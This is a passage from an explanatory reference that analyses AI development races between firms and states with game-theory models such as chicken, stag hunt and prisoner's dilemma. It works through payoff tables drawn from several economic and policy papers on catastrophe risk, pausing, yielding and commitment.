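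|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing from a tie at the threshold is not |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both profiles are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. Below it, each firm earns more from mutual racing than from mutual pacing, so this range is strictly a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The upper boundary is the extra growth a firm gets from speeding up while its rival's speed stays the same. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

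One of the paper's examples uses these numbers, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. In the pacing profile, the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Both firms then stay at the threshold indefinitely.

The leader slows because it expects the follower to stop racing when it catches up, whereas a chicken player yields because it expects its rival to carry on. If the follower were going to race forever, the leader would do better to race at once, as the previous section showed. An observer who saw only the first part of the race could mistake it for chicken, because one firm backs down while the other presses ahead.

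Above the upper boundary, a leader gains from stopping briefly at the threshold even if its rival never stops, because the time without danger is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up. This still isn't chicken, where neither mutual racing nor mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because the pacing profile is an equilibrium at that level of hazard. Since the lower boundary is always below the upper one, at least one of the two profiles is an equilibrium at every level of hazard.

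Even in the pacing profile, the leader races forever if safety is too far behind, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm in danger for too long. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider equilibria in which firms respond to the whole history of play. They find that a firm can benefit from pausing alone, even without a promise from its rival. If two firms are tied at the threshold, each can guarantee itself at least the payoff from permanent racing by racing. If one pauses instead, the other controls how far the frontier advances. That firm has a reason to wait for safety to improve, because a disaster would end its own profits too. Its caution protects the firm that paused, which can therefore count on a better payoff than racing guarantees.

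The same argument then works one step earlier. The other firm can pause first and count on this improved payoff later, which raises its own guaranteed payoff, and the reasoning repeats back through time. This gives each firm a minimum payoff in every equilibrium of this kind, which in turn implies an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The result holds only if the firms discount future profits heavily enough (at a rate above α) and safety advances at more than half the speed of racing.

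The usual advice for winning at chicken is to race and expect a rival who fears disaster to yield. This argument also relies on the rival's fear, but it recommends that a firm in this model pause and expect that fear to keep the rival from racing too far.

Firms can also take turns yielding, so that neither loses the contest. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and lies in the middle range, and a firm's own development is profitable enough (α greater than the discount rate plus the hazard), there is a turn-taking equilibrium that gives both firms a higher payoff than permanent pacing. Each firm gets its own period of risky development, and the prospect of a later turn makes it worthwhile for one firm to let the other go first.

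### Telling chicken from other one-sided restraint

In both models, the side that holds back does so because restraint suits it, not because its rival has outbluffed it. One-sided restraint therefore doesn't show that the players are in a game of chicken. Showing that requires knowing what the restrained side would have done if its rival had chosen differently.

| Side that holds back | If it expects the rival to hold back too | If it expects the rival to keep racing | Effect of a rival that looks more determined |
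|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken player** | Races | Holds back | Makes it hold back |
| **Frontrunner in the Subversion example** | Holds back | Holds back | None |
| **Leader in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range** | Holds back | Races | Makes it race |

The last column matters most for choosing a strategy. A laggard that sees the frontrunner pause might conclude that its own determination worked, and try to look more reckless next time. If the frontrunner was only waiting for the laggard to catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, looking more reckless would restart the race.

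In November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure the model met safety standards, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). A delay like that is compatible with all three rows of the table. It would be evidence for chicken if Anthropic held back because its rivals hadn't stopped, and would have gone ahead if they had.

Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on *The Selfish Moratorium*, is that one side may never have been racing. The reader thinks the race to superintelligence is mostly an American idea and that China mainly wants to spread cheap models through its industry. If that is right, Chinese restraint would reflect different aims, and China would not share the chicken player's preference for racing alone over mutual restraint.

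### Who should be expected to yield

In both models, the frontrunner is the one that slows down. It can still win at a lower speed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model its capability also determines the danger. But neither model has the payoffs of chicken, so this result may not hold in a game that does.

The independent-risk variant in the previous section can test this if the frontrunner now wins 90% of the time when both race and both systems stay under control. Each racer still brings an 8% risk, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing has a payoff of zero. The calculation is original to this reference.

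| | T | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner** | 0.20 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.62 |
| **Laggard** | 0.20 | 0 | −0.72 | −1.30 |

Once the frontrunner's chance of winning a mutual race is above about 78%, it prefers to race whatever the laggard does. The laggard still has the preferences of chicken, and it yields because it can predict that the frontrunner will race. When the frontrunner's chance is between 50% and about 78%, both sides have the preferences of chicken, and the payoffs alone don't determine who yields.

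Inequality also makes yielding more attractive to a side that badly fears defeat. In the variant where losing is as bad as winning is good, two equal rivals would both race. But a laggard with a 10% chance of winning would still yield, because it gets −1.64 if it yields and −2.06 if it races. It would probably lose either way, and racing would mainly add a second source of extinction risk.

The laggard does better to yield even if its weaker system is much less dangerous than the frontrunner's. If losing is again worth 0, this holds as long as the laggard's system would bring a risk of at least about 1.1%. Below that, a one-in-ten chance of the prize is worth the extra danger.

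The frontrunner pauses in the example from Roussel and colleagues, while the laggard yields in this one. This is partly because a careful frontrunner in the first model still wins 81% of the time, whereas a side that yields in the second gives up the prize completely. The models also differ in how they treat the laggard's system, which matters in the first model only if the laggard wins but adds to the danger in the second whoever wins.

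Whether the frontrunner yields may depend on how long its lead is compared with the delay that careful work would cause. A frontrunner that is a year ahead can take three extra months to work carefully and still expect to finish first, but if it is only a month ahead, the same delay could let its rival finish first. When the two sides are nearly equal, neither has a large lead to rely on, so who yields depends on beliefs and tactics.

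A laggard may also press on when the payoffs favour yielding. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fall behind turn to unsafe development, which is closer to what the laggard does in Subversion than to yielding. The experiment doesn't test chicken directly, because unsafe development pays more in each round whether the rival is safe (2.4 instead of 1) or unsafe (2 instead of 0.6). A player who looks only at the current round therefore has no reason to yield.

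Which side yields can depend more on how much risk each side sees than on which is ahead. In the earlier example with two estimates of the risk, the more worried side yielded to the less worried one, and this can happen whether the worried side is ahead or behind. If less worried developers also take less care, the outcome is more dangerous than it would be if each racer posed the same 8% risk.

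## The view that yielding makes no one safe

Unlike a driver who swerves, a developer that yields can still die if its rival's system fails. Some critics of the chicken model conclude that a side that yields gives up the prize without becoming any safer, so a side that expects its rival to race should race as well.

This objection works only if total risk stays about the same when one side stops. The yielder can remain in danger and still be right to yield. In the earlier example with independent risks, yielding was the better choice because it cut the total risk from about 15% to 8%. In two economic models, total risk does stay about the same, for different reasons.

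### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy AGI. The game ends when one of them does. That state is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of building it, q the chance that it is safe, C the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and f the follower's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

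- Leader: (1 − f)qV − (1 − q)C − I
- Follower: fqV − (1 − q)C

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)C, is the same for leading and following, so it cancels out when the two are compared, as it did in the LessWrong model. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Leading beats following when V is above the preemption threshold, I/[(1 − 2f)q], which doesn't depend on C.

A state with no rival would compare deploying with leaving things as they are. It would deploy only if the leader's payoff was above zero, which requires V to exceed [I + (1 − q)C]/[(1 − f)q]. Tan calls this break-even point the survival threshold, and it does rise with C.

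Suppose that building the system costs 10, the chance of a safe deployment is 0.5 and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state in this region expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. If the prize is worth 50 and a catastrophe is worth −100, the leader expects −35 and the follower −50. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000, they expect −485 and −500, so leading is still better by 15. A worse catastrophe only widens the region, since it raises the break-even threshold without changing the other.

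Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious AI disaster short of extinction, would probably not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. But the probability of catastrophe still matters, even though its size cancels out, because the leader wins the prize only if its system is safe. If both states lowered their estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.25 after a warning shot, the preemption threshold would double to 40.

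The cancellation also depends on both sides bearing the same cost. Tan considers making the leader alone liable for an unsafe deployment. In the first row of the table, a liability of 200, twice the cost of the catastrophe to one state, would raise the preemption threshold to 220, the point at which deployment breaks even for the two states together. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, and thinks the idea is more useful for survivable disasters.

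Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to go first. If the follower got a quarter of it, the preemption threshold would double to 40, and if the two shared it equally, neither would gain by going first.

### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Tan uses the same algebra to explain why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to AI. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back survives because the threat of retaliation stops its enemy from striking, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. Here q is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and striking first is worthwhile only when V is above [I + (1 − q)C]/q. With the numbers in the table, this threshold rises from 120 to 1,020 as war becomes more destructive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

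A state that waits in the AI race cannot rely on retaliation, as Hunter Ash also argued. According to a popular account of the argument published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing are already in the suicide region, each aware that the technology is unsafe but more afraid of the other getting it first.

However, the two calculations rest on different assumptions about the rival. The nuclear calculation compares striking with a world in which nobody strikes, while the AI calculation compares deploying only with a world in which the rival deploys.

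Adding the missing comparison makes the game a stag hunt, with R > T > P > S in the notation of the earlier sections. If the prize is worth 50 and a catastrophe is a loss of 100, each state gets 0 when neither deploys. A state that deploys alone gets −35, and its rival gets −50. If both try to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, each has an expected payoff of −42.5.

With these payoffs, a state does better to wait if it thinks its rival is less than about 82% likely to try to deploy. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to about 98%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal unless the rival is almost certain to try to deploy.

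Tan cites a similar result from a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that the report describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way each side should assume the other will accelerate. That may be a fair description of the United States and China, but it is an assumption about how they behave and doesn't follow from the payoffs.

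He also relaxes the assumption. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival would not be able to deploy for a long time, the leader could go back to the break-even rule and put safety first. He expects this to change when deployment becomes possible, because a laggard that learns its rival is nearly ready might rush out an unsafe system.

This reply makes mutual restraint possible, but it doesn't make the game chicken. A state that is sure its rival will deploy still does better to try to deploy first. Yielding is the better response only if the rival's system is safer, or the total danger smaller, when only one side is racing.

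### Whose system is safer

The catastrophe cancels out only if both sides are equally likely to deploy a safe system. When the follower gets none of the prize, the advantage of leading is

q(own) × V − I + C × [q(own) − q(rival)].

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, which grows stronger the more it fears disaster. Tan thinks the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all justified joining the race by arguing that someone less trustworthy would otherwise win.

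The table shows the preemption threshold for a state that estimates its own chance of deploying safely at 50%. The cost of building the system is again 10.

| Its estimate of the rival's chance | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10 | Below zero |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 55% | 30 | 120 |

In the top row, a difference of five percentage points is enough to make a state that greatly fears disaster deploy even if AGI is worth nothing to it. If each side thinks it is the safer one, both race, although they can't both be right.

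In the bottom row, the state thinks its rival is safer, so the same term makes it less willing to try to go first. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more valuable the prize must be before it tries. Governments and companies may seldom think their rivals are safer, but a rival may be safer just because nobody is racing against it, even if its engineers and intentions are no better.

In Tan's own model, q rises with the time t that a state spends on safety research. He writes q = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of research progress. His comparison between leading and following assumes that t is the same whichever state deploys the system. If a state without a competitor would take longer, yielding does improve safety somewhat.

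Suppose that a state racing a rival has a 50% chance of deploying safely, while a state whose rival yields takes about three-quarters longer and so has a 70% chance. The prize is worth 80, a catastrophe −100 and building the system −10. A state then expects 16 if only it races, 0 if neither does, −30 if only its rival does and −35 if both do. These are the payoffs of chicken, although only one system is ever deployed and its failure would hurt both sides equally.

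This example assumes that haste greatly lowers the chance of success. If a state left alone had only a 55% chance of success, yielding alone would be worth −45, which is worse than racing. The example also assumes that the remaining developer would use the extra time on safety. A company with impatient investors, or a government that doubts its rival has stopped, might not slow down.

### The least careful developer sets the risk

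*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a conclusion like Tan's from a different starting point. In its model, every developer has a system to compete with and chooses how tightly to restrict it. A less restricted system is stronger but more dangerous. Everyone suffers a catastrophe if any developer exceeds a critical level of danger, which is the same for all developers but unknown to them. The total risk therefore depends only on the least restricted system.

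Polborn's example is the fear among some Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. If that had been possible, a German bomb could have done it, just as an American one could. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk. But giving up the American bomb would have removed the danger only if Germany had given up its own.

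A developer that is more careful than its rival can always loosen its restrictions to the rival's level, which improves its chance of winning and leaves the total risk the same. So in any equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, all developers are equally careful. In chicken, by contrast, the only such equilibria have one side racing and the other yielding. Polborn's result holds even if one developer cares much less about winning than the other.

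The developers' shared level of caution depends on the one that values winning most, because it lasts only if that developer doesn't want to take more risk. All developers being completely reckless is always an equilibrium too, because a developer that is careful alone makes nobody safer.

In Polborn's worked example, the risk rises in proportion to how unrestricted the least restricted system is. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, using his formula for developers who value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. A developer that is 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time when strength matters moderately and 95% of the time when strength is decisive.

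| Number of developers | Strength matters moderately | Strength is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk in this example, since it would have nobody to beat. The danger is greatest with two developers, and Polborn proves that this holds whenever the value of the prize is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to win the contest, but a catastrophe would harm the developer that causes it just as much.

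Gan finds the opposite in his model of competing AI labs, where the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 75% with three. The results differ because the models assign the danger differently. In Gan's main case, each lab's system contributes a share of the total hazard. That share shrinks as labs are added, so each lab has less reason to slow down for its own sake. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than everyone else brings the whole additional risk on itself, and the claim that two rivals are the worst number depends on that assumption.

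Polborn points out that his other main result is also limited, because it assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If a stronger system also required expensive investment, a developer that valued winning much less than its rival might stay behind, and one-sided restraint would return. This exception could matter in practice because building frontier AI is extremely expensive. But that developer would be holding back to save money rather than to avoid a crash, as a player in chicken does.

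Restraint can still reduce risk in the model. If the less careful developer tightens its restrictions, the total risk falls until that developer is as careful as its rival. Similarly, in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends on the more advanced firm, so only a pause by the leader reduces it. In these models, yielding fails to make anyone safer only when the side that yields wasn't determining the risk.

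The assumption that only one system matters is also questionable. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways, including through the misuse of systems that do what their owners want, and that some of these could happen long after the first AGI. If so, one safe deployment doesn't rule out a later catastrophe, and each additional developer adds to the risk.

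### Whether one side's restraint lowers total risk

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the most direct recent work on this question, simulates a leader and a follower that starts six months behind and never slows down. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each side's systems create their own danger during this period, and each side's safety research reduces it.

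The table compares four policies for the leader. In the middle column, the danger ends for both sides as soon as either finishes, for example because the winner can then defend everyone against unsafe systems. In the last column, the danger from each side continues until that side finishes.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both sides run to completion |
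|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and move research computing to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pause for 12 months and give all computing to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slow down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

If the first side to finish ends the danger, a 12-month pause by the leader alone is almost as good as a pause by both sides, which gives 27%. One reason is that the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it slows down and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan derives the 81% from assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to catch up, not from direct measurement.

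If both sides run to completion, the leader's pause does little by itself, because the follower eventually goes through the same dangerous period with less safety research. The result improves a great deal if safety knowledge spreads. When the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% falls to 47%. A leader that yields could therefore do more for its own safety by sharing its findings with its rival than by pausing alone.

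The risk ceiling shows that one-sided restraint can make matters worse. The ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, and for a while both sides have such systems.

Even without a rival, whether a pause reduces risk depends on when it begins. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each step forward. A pause stops only the second. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the lab waits and avoids 0.201 later, which raises the chance of survival by almost a fifth. The two effects are equal if the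 pause begins in month 12.8, and a later pause increases the risk. Even the benefit of an early pause assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger from training. If the danger grew faster than that, a lab that hurried to catch up after its pause could increase the overall risk.

Gan chose the numbers in these scenarios for illustration, including the 75% risk from the leader's systems at full speed. With so high a risk, the leader has one of the two preferences of a chicken player, because it would rather keep waiting than race if the follower secretly breaks a mutual pause. The leader's threat to restart is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough that the leader would rather restart, and the threat becomes credible. Progress on safety can therefore remove a side's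 reason to yield.

Evidence from real developers could narrow the disagreement. If a company tests its systems for longer after a competitor slows down, haste is part of the danger and yielding reduces it. If it keeps to the same schedule, Tan's assumption is more plausible. It would also help to know how often systems from different developers fail in the same ways, since that affects how much risk a second developer adds. If a laggard's progress slows when the leader stops releasing models or publishing research, that would support Gan's estimate of how much the laggard copies.

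Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on how effective these are in the long term. Gan's results are most sensitive to the assumption about whether the first side to finish can protect everyone from the other side's system. That assumption is also the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the answer until one side has finished.

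## The view that winning an unsafe race is no prize

In chicken, each side wants its rival to yield so that it can race alone. Some critics argue that racing alone is not worth wanting. If the winner will probably lose control of its system, the payoff from racing alone (T) is lower than the payoff from both sides holding back (R). Each side then races only because it expects the other to. The rivals' problem is therefore a lack of trust, and signaling determination to race makes it worse.

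The previous section's critics doubted that yielding to a racer makes anyone safer. That objection is compatible with the view that winning an unsafe race is no prize, and someone who accepts both thinks the race is a stag hunt.

### When the danger outweighs the head start

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI whatever they choose, so yielding in this model means proceeding more carefully rather than stopping.

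The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country at the baseline pace has a smaller chance, x, against one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. The payoffs are:

- R = (A + B)/2 if both keep to the baseline
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c for accelerating alone
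- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c for keeping to the baseline alone
- P = (A + B)/2 − c if both accelerate

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable and the game is a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The head start is then worth 16.

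| Cost of catastrophe | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 66 | 60 | 34 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 30 | 46 | 60 | 14 | 30 | Stag hunt |

Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, but a cost of just over 16 is enough to make restraint stable because two careful countries still have an even chance each of winning. If restraint meant that nobody built AGI and each country got 0, accelerating alone would be worthwhile until c reached 76.

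In the stag hunt with c at 30, a country prefers restraint only if it thinks its rival is less than about 47% likely to accelerate. With c at 160, that threshold rises to 90%.

An appendix to the report considers chicken and calls its conditions unrealistic. The payoffs above produce chicken only if c is negative, meaning that haste makes the world safer. This is because a second racer adds no danger in this model, as in the LessWrong one. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation. If the cost were higher when both countries accelerated, the game would be chicken when the head start was worth more than the danger from one accelerating country but less than the extra danger from a second. If the cost were 10 with one country accelerating, it would have to exceed 26 with both.

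### Profits along the way

The report also has a version that lasts for many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and the countries then collect interim returns, such as revenue from weaker systems. Let C be a country's return when both keep to the baseline, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

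[(1 − p)/p] × (head start − c) < C − F.

Suppose p is 0.9 and c is 30, so the final prize does not justify the danger. Restraint still breaks down if accelerating alone earns more than about 1.6 extra per round. The further off AGI is, the smaller the extra profit needed to break restraint. Conversely, with c at 10, where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes stable if joint caution earns at least about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone.

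A bad final prize is therefore not enough to stop a race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms and similarly find that once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman claim that, under these assumptions, a state would have to survive three dangers to win the race.

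A race could cause a war before anyone won it, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres or chip factories. Better security wouldn't solve this, since a country that could no longer keep up by stealing the technology would have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

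The winner might lose control of its system, which could defeat the winner's own army if it could defeat every foreign one. The system's abilities would probably have to improve extremely fast for the winner to gain such an advantage before rivals could respond, and that would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country. In the United States, they could use it to end the liberal democracy that the project was meant to defend.

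This argument ties the size of the prize to the size of the danger. Someone who doubts that AI will improve so suddenly must also doubt the decisive advantage. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument alone can't show that the danger is large enough to push T below R.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the printed table gives it 2 and the defector 0, which would make the game harmony. But they write that a state should defect against a defector, so these two numbers are probably the wrong way round. With the numbers swapped, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This threshold falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual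 cooperation and mutual defection widens, which is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

Another of their examples shows how trust can fail. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. The United States then builds purely out of fear, even though it places no value on winning. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building below 10%.

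### Whether winning brings dominance

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the decisive advantage itself. They start with the payoffs they think supporters of racing have in mind, and revise them after each stage of their argument. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
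| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

They think dominance may require being many steps ahead, not just one, and a lead that long is hard to keep. A rival state could sabotage the data centres or steal the model, and AI companies' security in 2025 could not reliably prevent such theft. If AI began to speed up its own development, a large gap might open quickly, but the risk that nobody would control the leading system might also grow.

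These doubts lower T only to the level of R. The game becomes a stag hunt in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the gains that cooperation could achieve. Their case therefore depends on both victory being disappointing and restraint being valuable.

S stays at 0 throughout, which is questionable. If the winner can't dominate the loser, losing is less frightening and S should rise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, a point they otherwise set aside. If that put P below 0, the game in the second row would be chicken and the game in the last row would be harmony.

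*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a side should do if its rival is certain to race, a case in which the best responses in chicken and the stag hunt are opposite. It leaves this open because, it argues, no rival is certain to race and a side's own behaviour affects what its rival does.

### One threat, two effects

A show of determination that would make a chicken player yield gives a stag hunt player a reason to race. In the RAND example of a stag hunt, where c is 30, and the earlier chicken example, where each racer brings an independent 8% risk, the rival happens to change its choice at almost the same point, when it thinks the chance of facing a racer is 46% or 47%. If a government announces a crash programme and its rival's estimate of that chance jumps from 20% to 60%, the rival stops racing in the chicken example but starts racing in the stag hunt.

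| | Rival's best choice before the announcement | Rival's best choice after it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | Race | Yield |
| **Stag hunt** | Yield | Race |

If the government in the stag hunt then goes ahead, each side gets 30, when it could have had 60.

American institutions have made statements of this kind. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. Katzke and Futerman think that Dario Amodei's similar language about using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, partly because governments were investing relatively little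 in frontier systems. If they were right, statements like these could have started one.

The effect of a threat depends on the rival's payoffs, not the threatener's. A government could be right that it would yield to a determined rival, and still provoke that rival by assuming the rival would yield too.

### Playing chicken on mistaken beliefs

A defender of the chicken model can reply that leaders act on their own estimates of the danger, which may be too low. A leader who puts the risk below the switching point, where T equals R, prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, whatever the true risk. The RAND model leaves this out because both countries in it assess the risks in the same way, and Abraham and colleagues say that differing perceptions would change the results.

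In the earlier example with independent risks, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is worth 0. If each racer's true risk is 12%, the game is harmony and neither side should race. But if both leaders believe the risk is 8%, they will play chicken. The one that gets the other to yield will think its position is worth 0.20, when it is actually worth −0.20. On this reply, leaders may compete for the prize even if the critics are right that it is worthless.

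The outcome depends, though, on which mistake the leaders make. Suppose a leader puts the risk from its own system at 2% and the risk from its rival's at 20%. It then expects 0.80 from racing alone, −1.55 from a mutual race and −1.80 from yielding alone. These are the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, so it will race whatever its rival does. In this example, a leader has the preferences of chicken only if it puts the risk from its own system between about 5.3% and 10%, however dangerous it thinks the rival's is. If both leaders are as confident in their own systems as this one, both will race, and neither can frighten the other into stopping.

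### What leaders say about the risk

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (August 2026) cites the figures of 10% or more from Amodei and Musk. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said the probability of doom was "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called it "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible. Altman and Hassabis have both criticised putting a number on it. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign.

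The post offers less evidence about governments. It says that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but it gives no probability from him or from any American official. It also doesn't date the company leaders' individual remarks, so they may not reflect what those leaders believed in 2026.

A leader who says the risk is "not zero" could be playing any game in this reference, and even a precise figure would not be enough to identify which one. A figure of 10% may mean the risk from a single developer or the total risk from all of them. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk from each racer is exactly at the switching point. But if 10% is the total from two equal and independent racers, each contributes about 5.1%, and the game is just inside the range for a prisoner's dilemma.

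According to *Against racing to AGI*, Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. If they think losing the race would be that bad, they are less likely to be playing chicken.

The fact that companies continue to race doesn't refute the critics, since stag hunt players who distrust each other race too.

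## Whether a developer or state can commit itself to race

A player in chicken yields to a rival that is sure to race, so a side can win by making itself unable to yield, as long as its rival finds out in time. The usual illustration is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching. The other driver can then avoid a crash only by swerving.

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that freedom of choice can weaken a bargainer, because it includes the freedom to give in. Announcing an intention to race doesn't remove that freedom. A driver in Chicken who says he won't swerve can still do so while he has a steering wheel, and he will want to if the other car keeps coming.

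### How moving first decides the game

The table shows the earlier chicken example with independent risks of 8%. A's payoff comes first.

| | B yields | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −0.72, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.72 | −0.96, −0.96 |

If A commits to racing first, only the bottom row remains. B then gets −0.72 by yielding or −0.96 by racing, so it yields and A gets 0.20. If B commits first, only the right-hand column remains, and A yields.

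The tactic has four requirements:

1. A must commit before B does. If B has already committed, A's commitment guarantees a crash.
2. B must see the commitment before making its own choice.
3. B must believe it. B doesn't need to be certain, because in this example it does better to yield once it thinks A is more than about 46% likely to race.
4. A must be unable to undo the commitment cheaply when it sees that B hasn't yielded.

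A commitment can also take the form of a penalty, such as a payment that A would owe if it slowed down. When both sides race, A could gain 0.24 by yielding, so the penalty must exceed 0.24 to remove the temptation. That is about a quarter of the value of a safe win, which is 1 in this example. A worse catastrophe requires a larger penalty, one above 0.39 if doom is 11 times as bad as winning is good, rather than nine times.

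### When both sides commit

Since each side wants to commit first, both may commit before either knows what the other has done. They then both race and each get −0.96, although either would have yielded if it had known the other had committed.

Suppose each side decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to racing or wait. If only one commits, the other then sees this and yields. If both wait, they play the ordinary game, which is worth −0.33 to each in its mixed equilibrium.

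| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | −0.33, −0.33 | −0.72, 0.20 |
| **A commits** | 0.20, −0.72 | −0.96, −0.96 |

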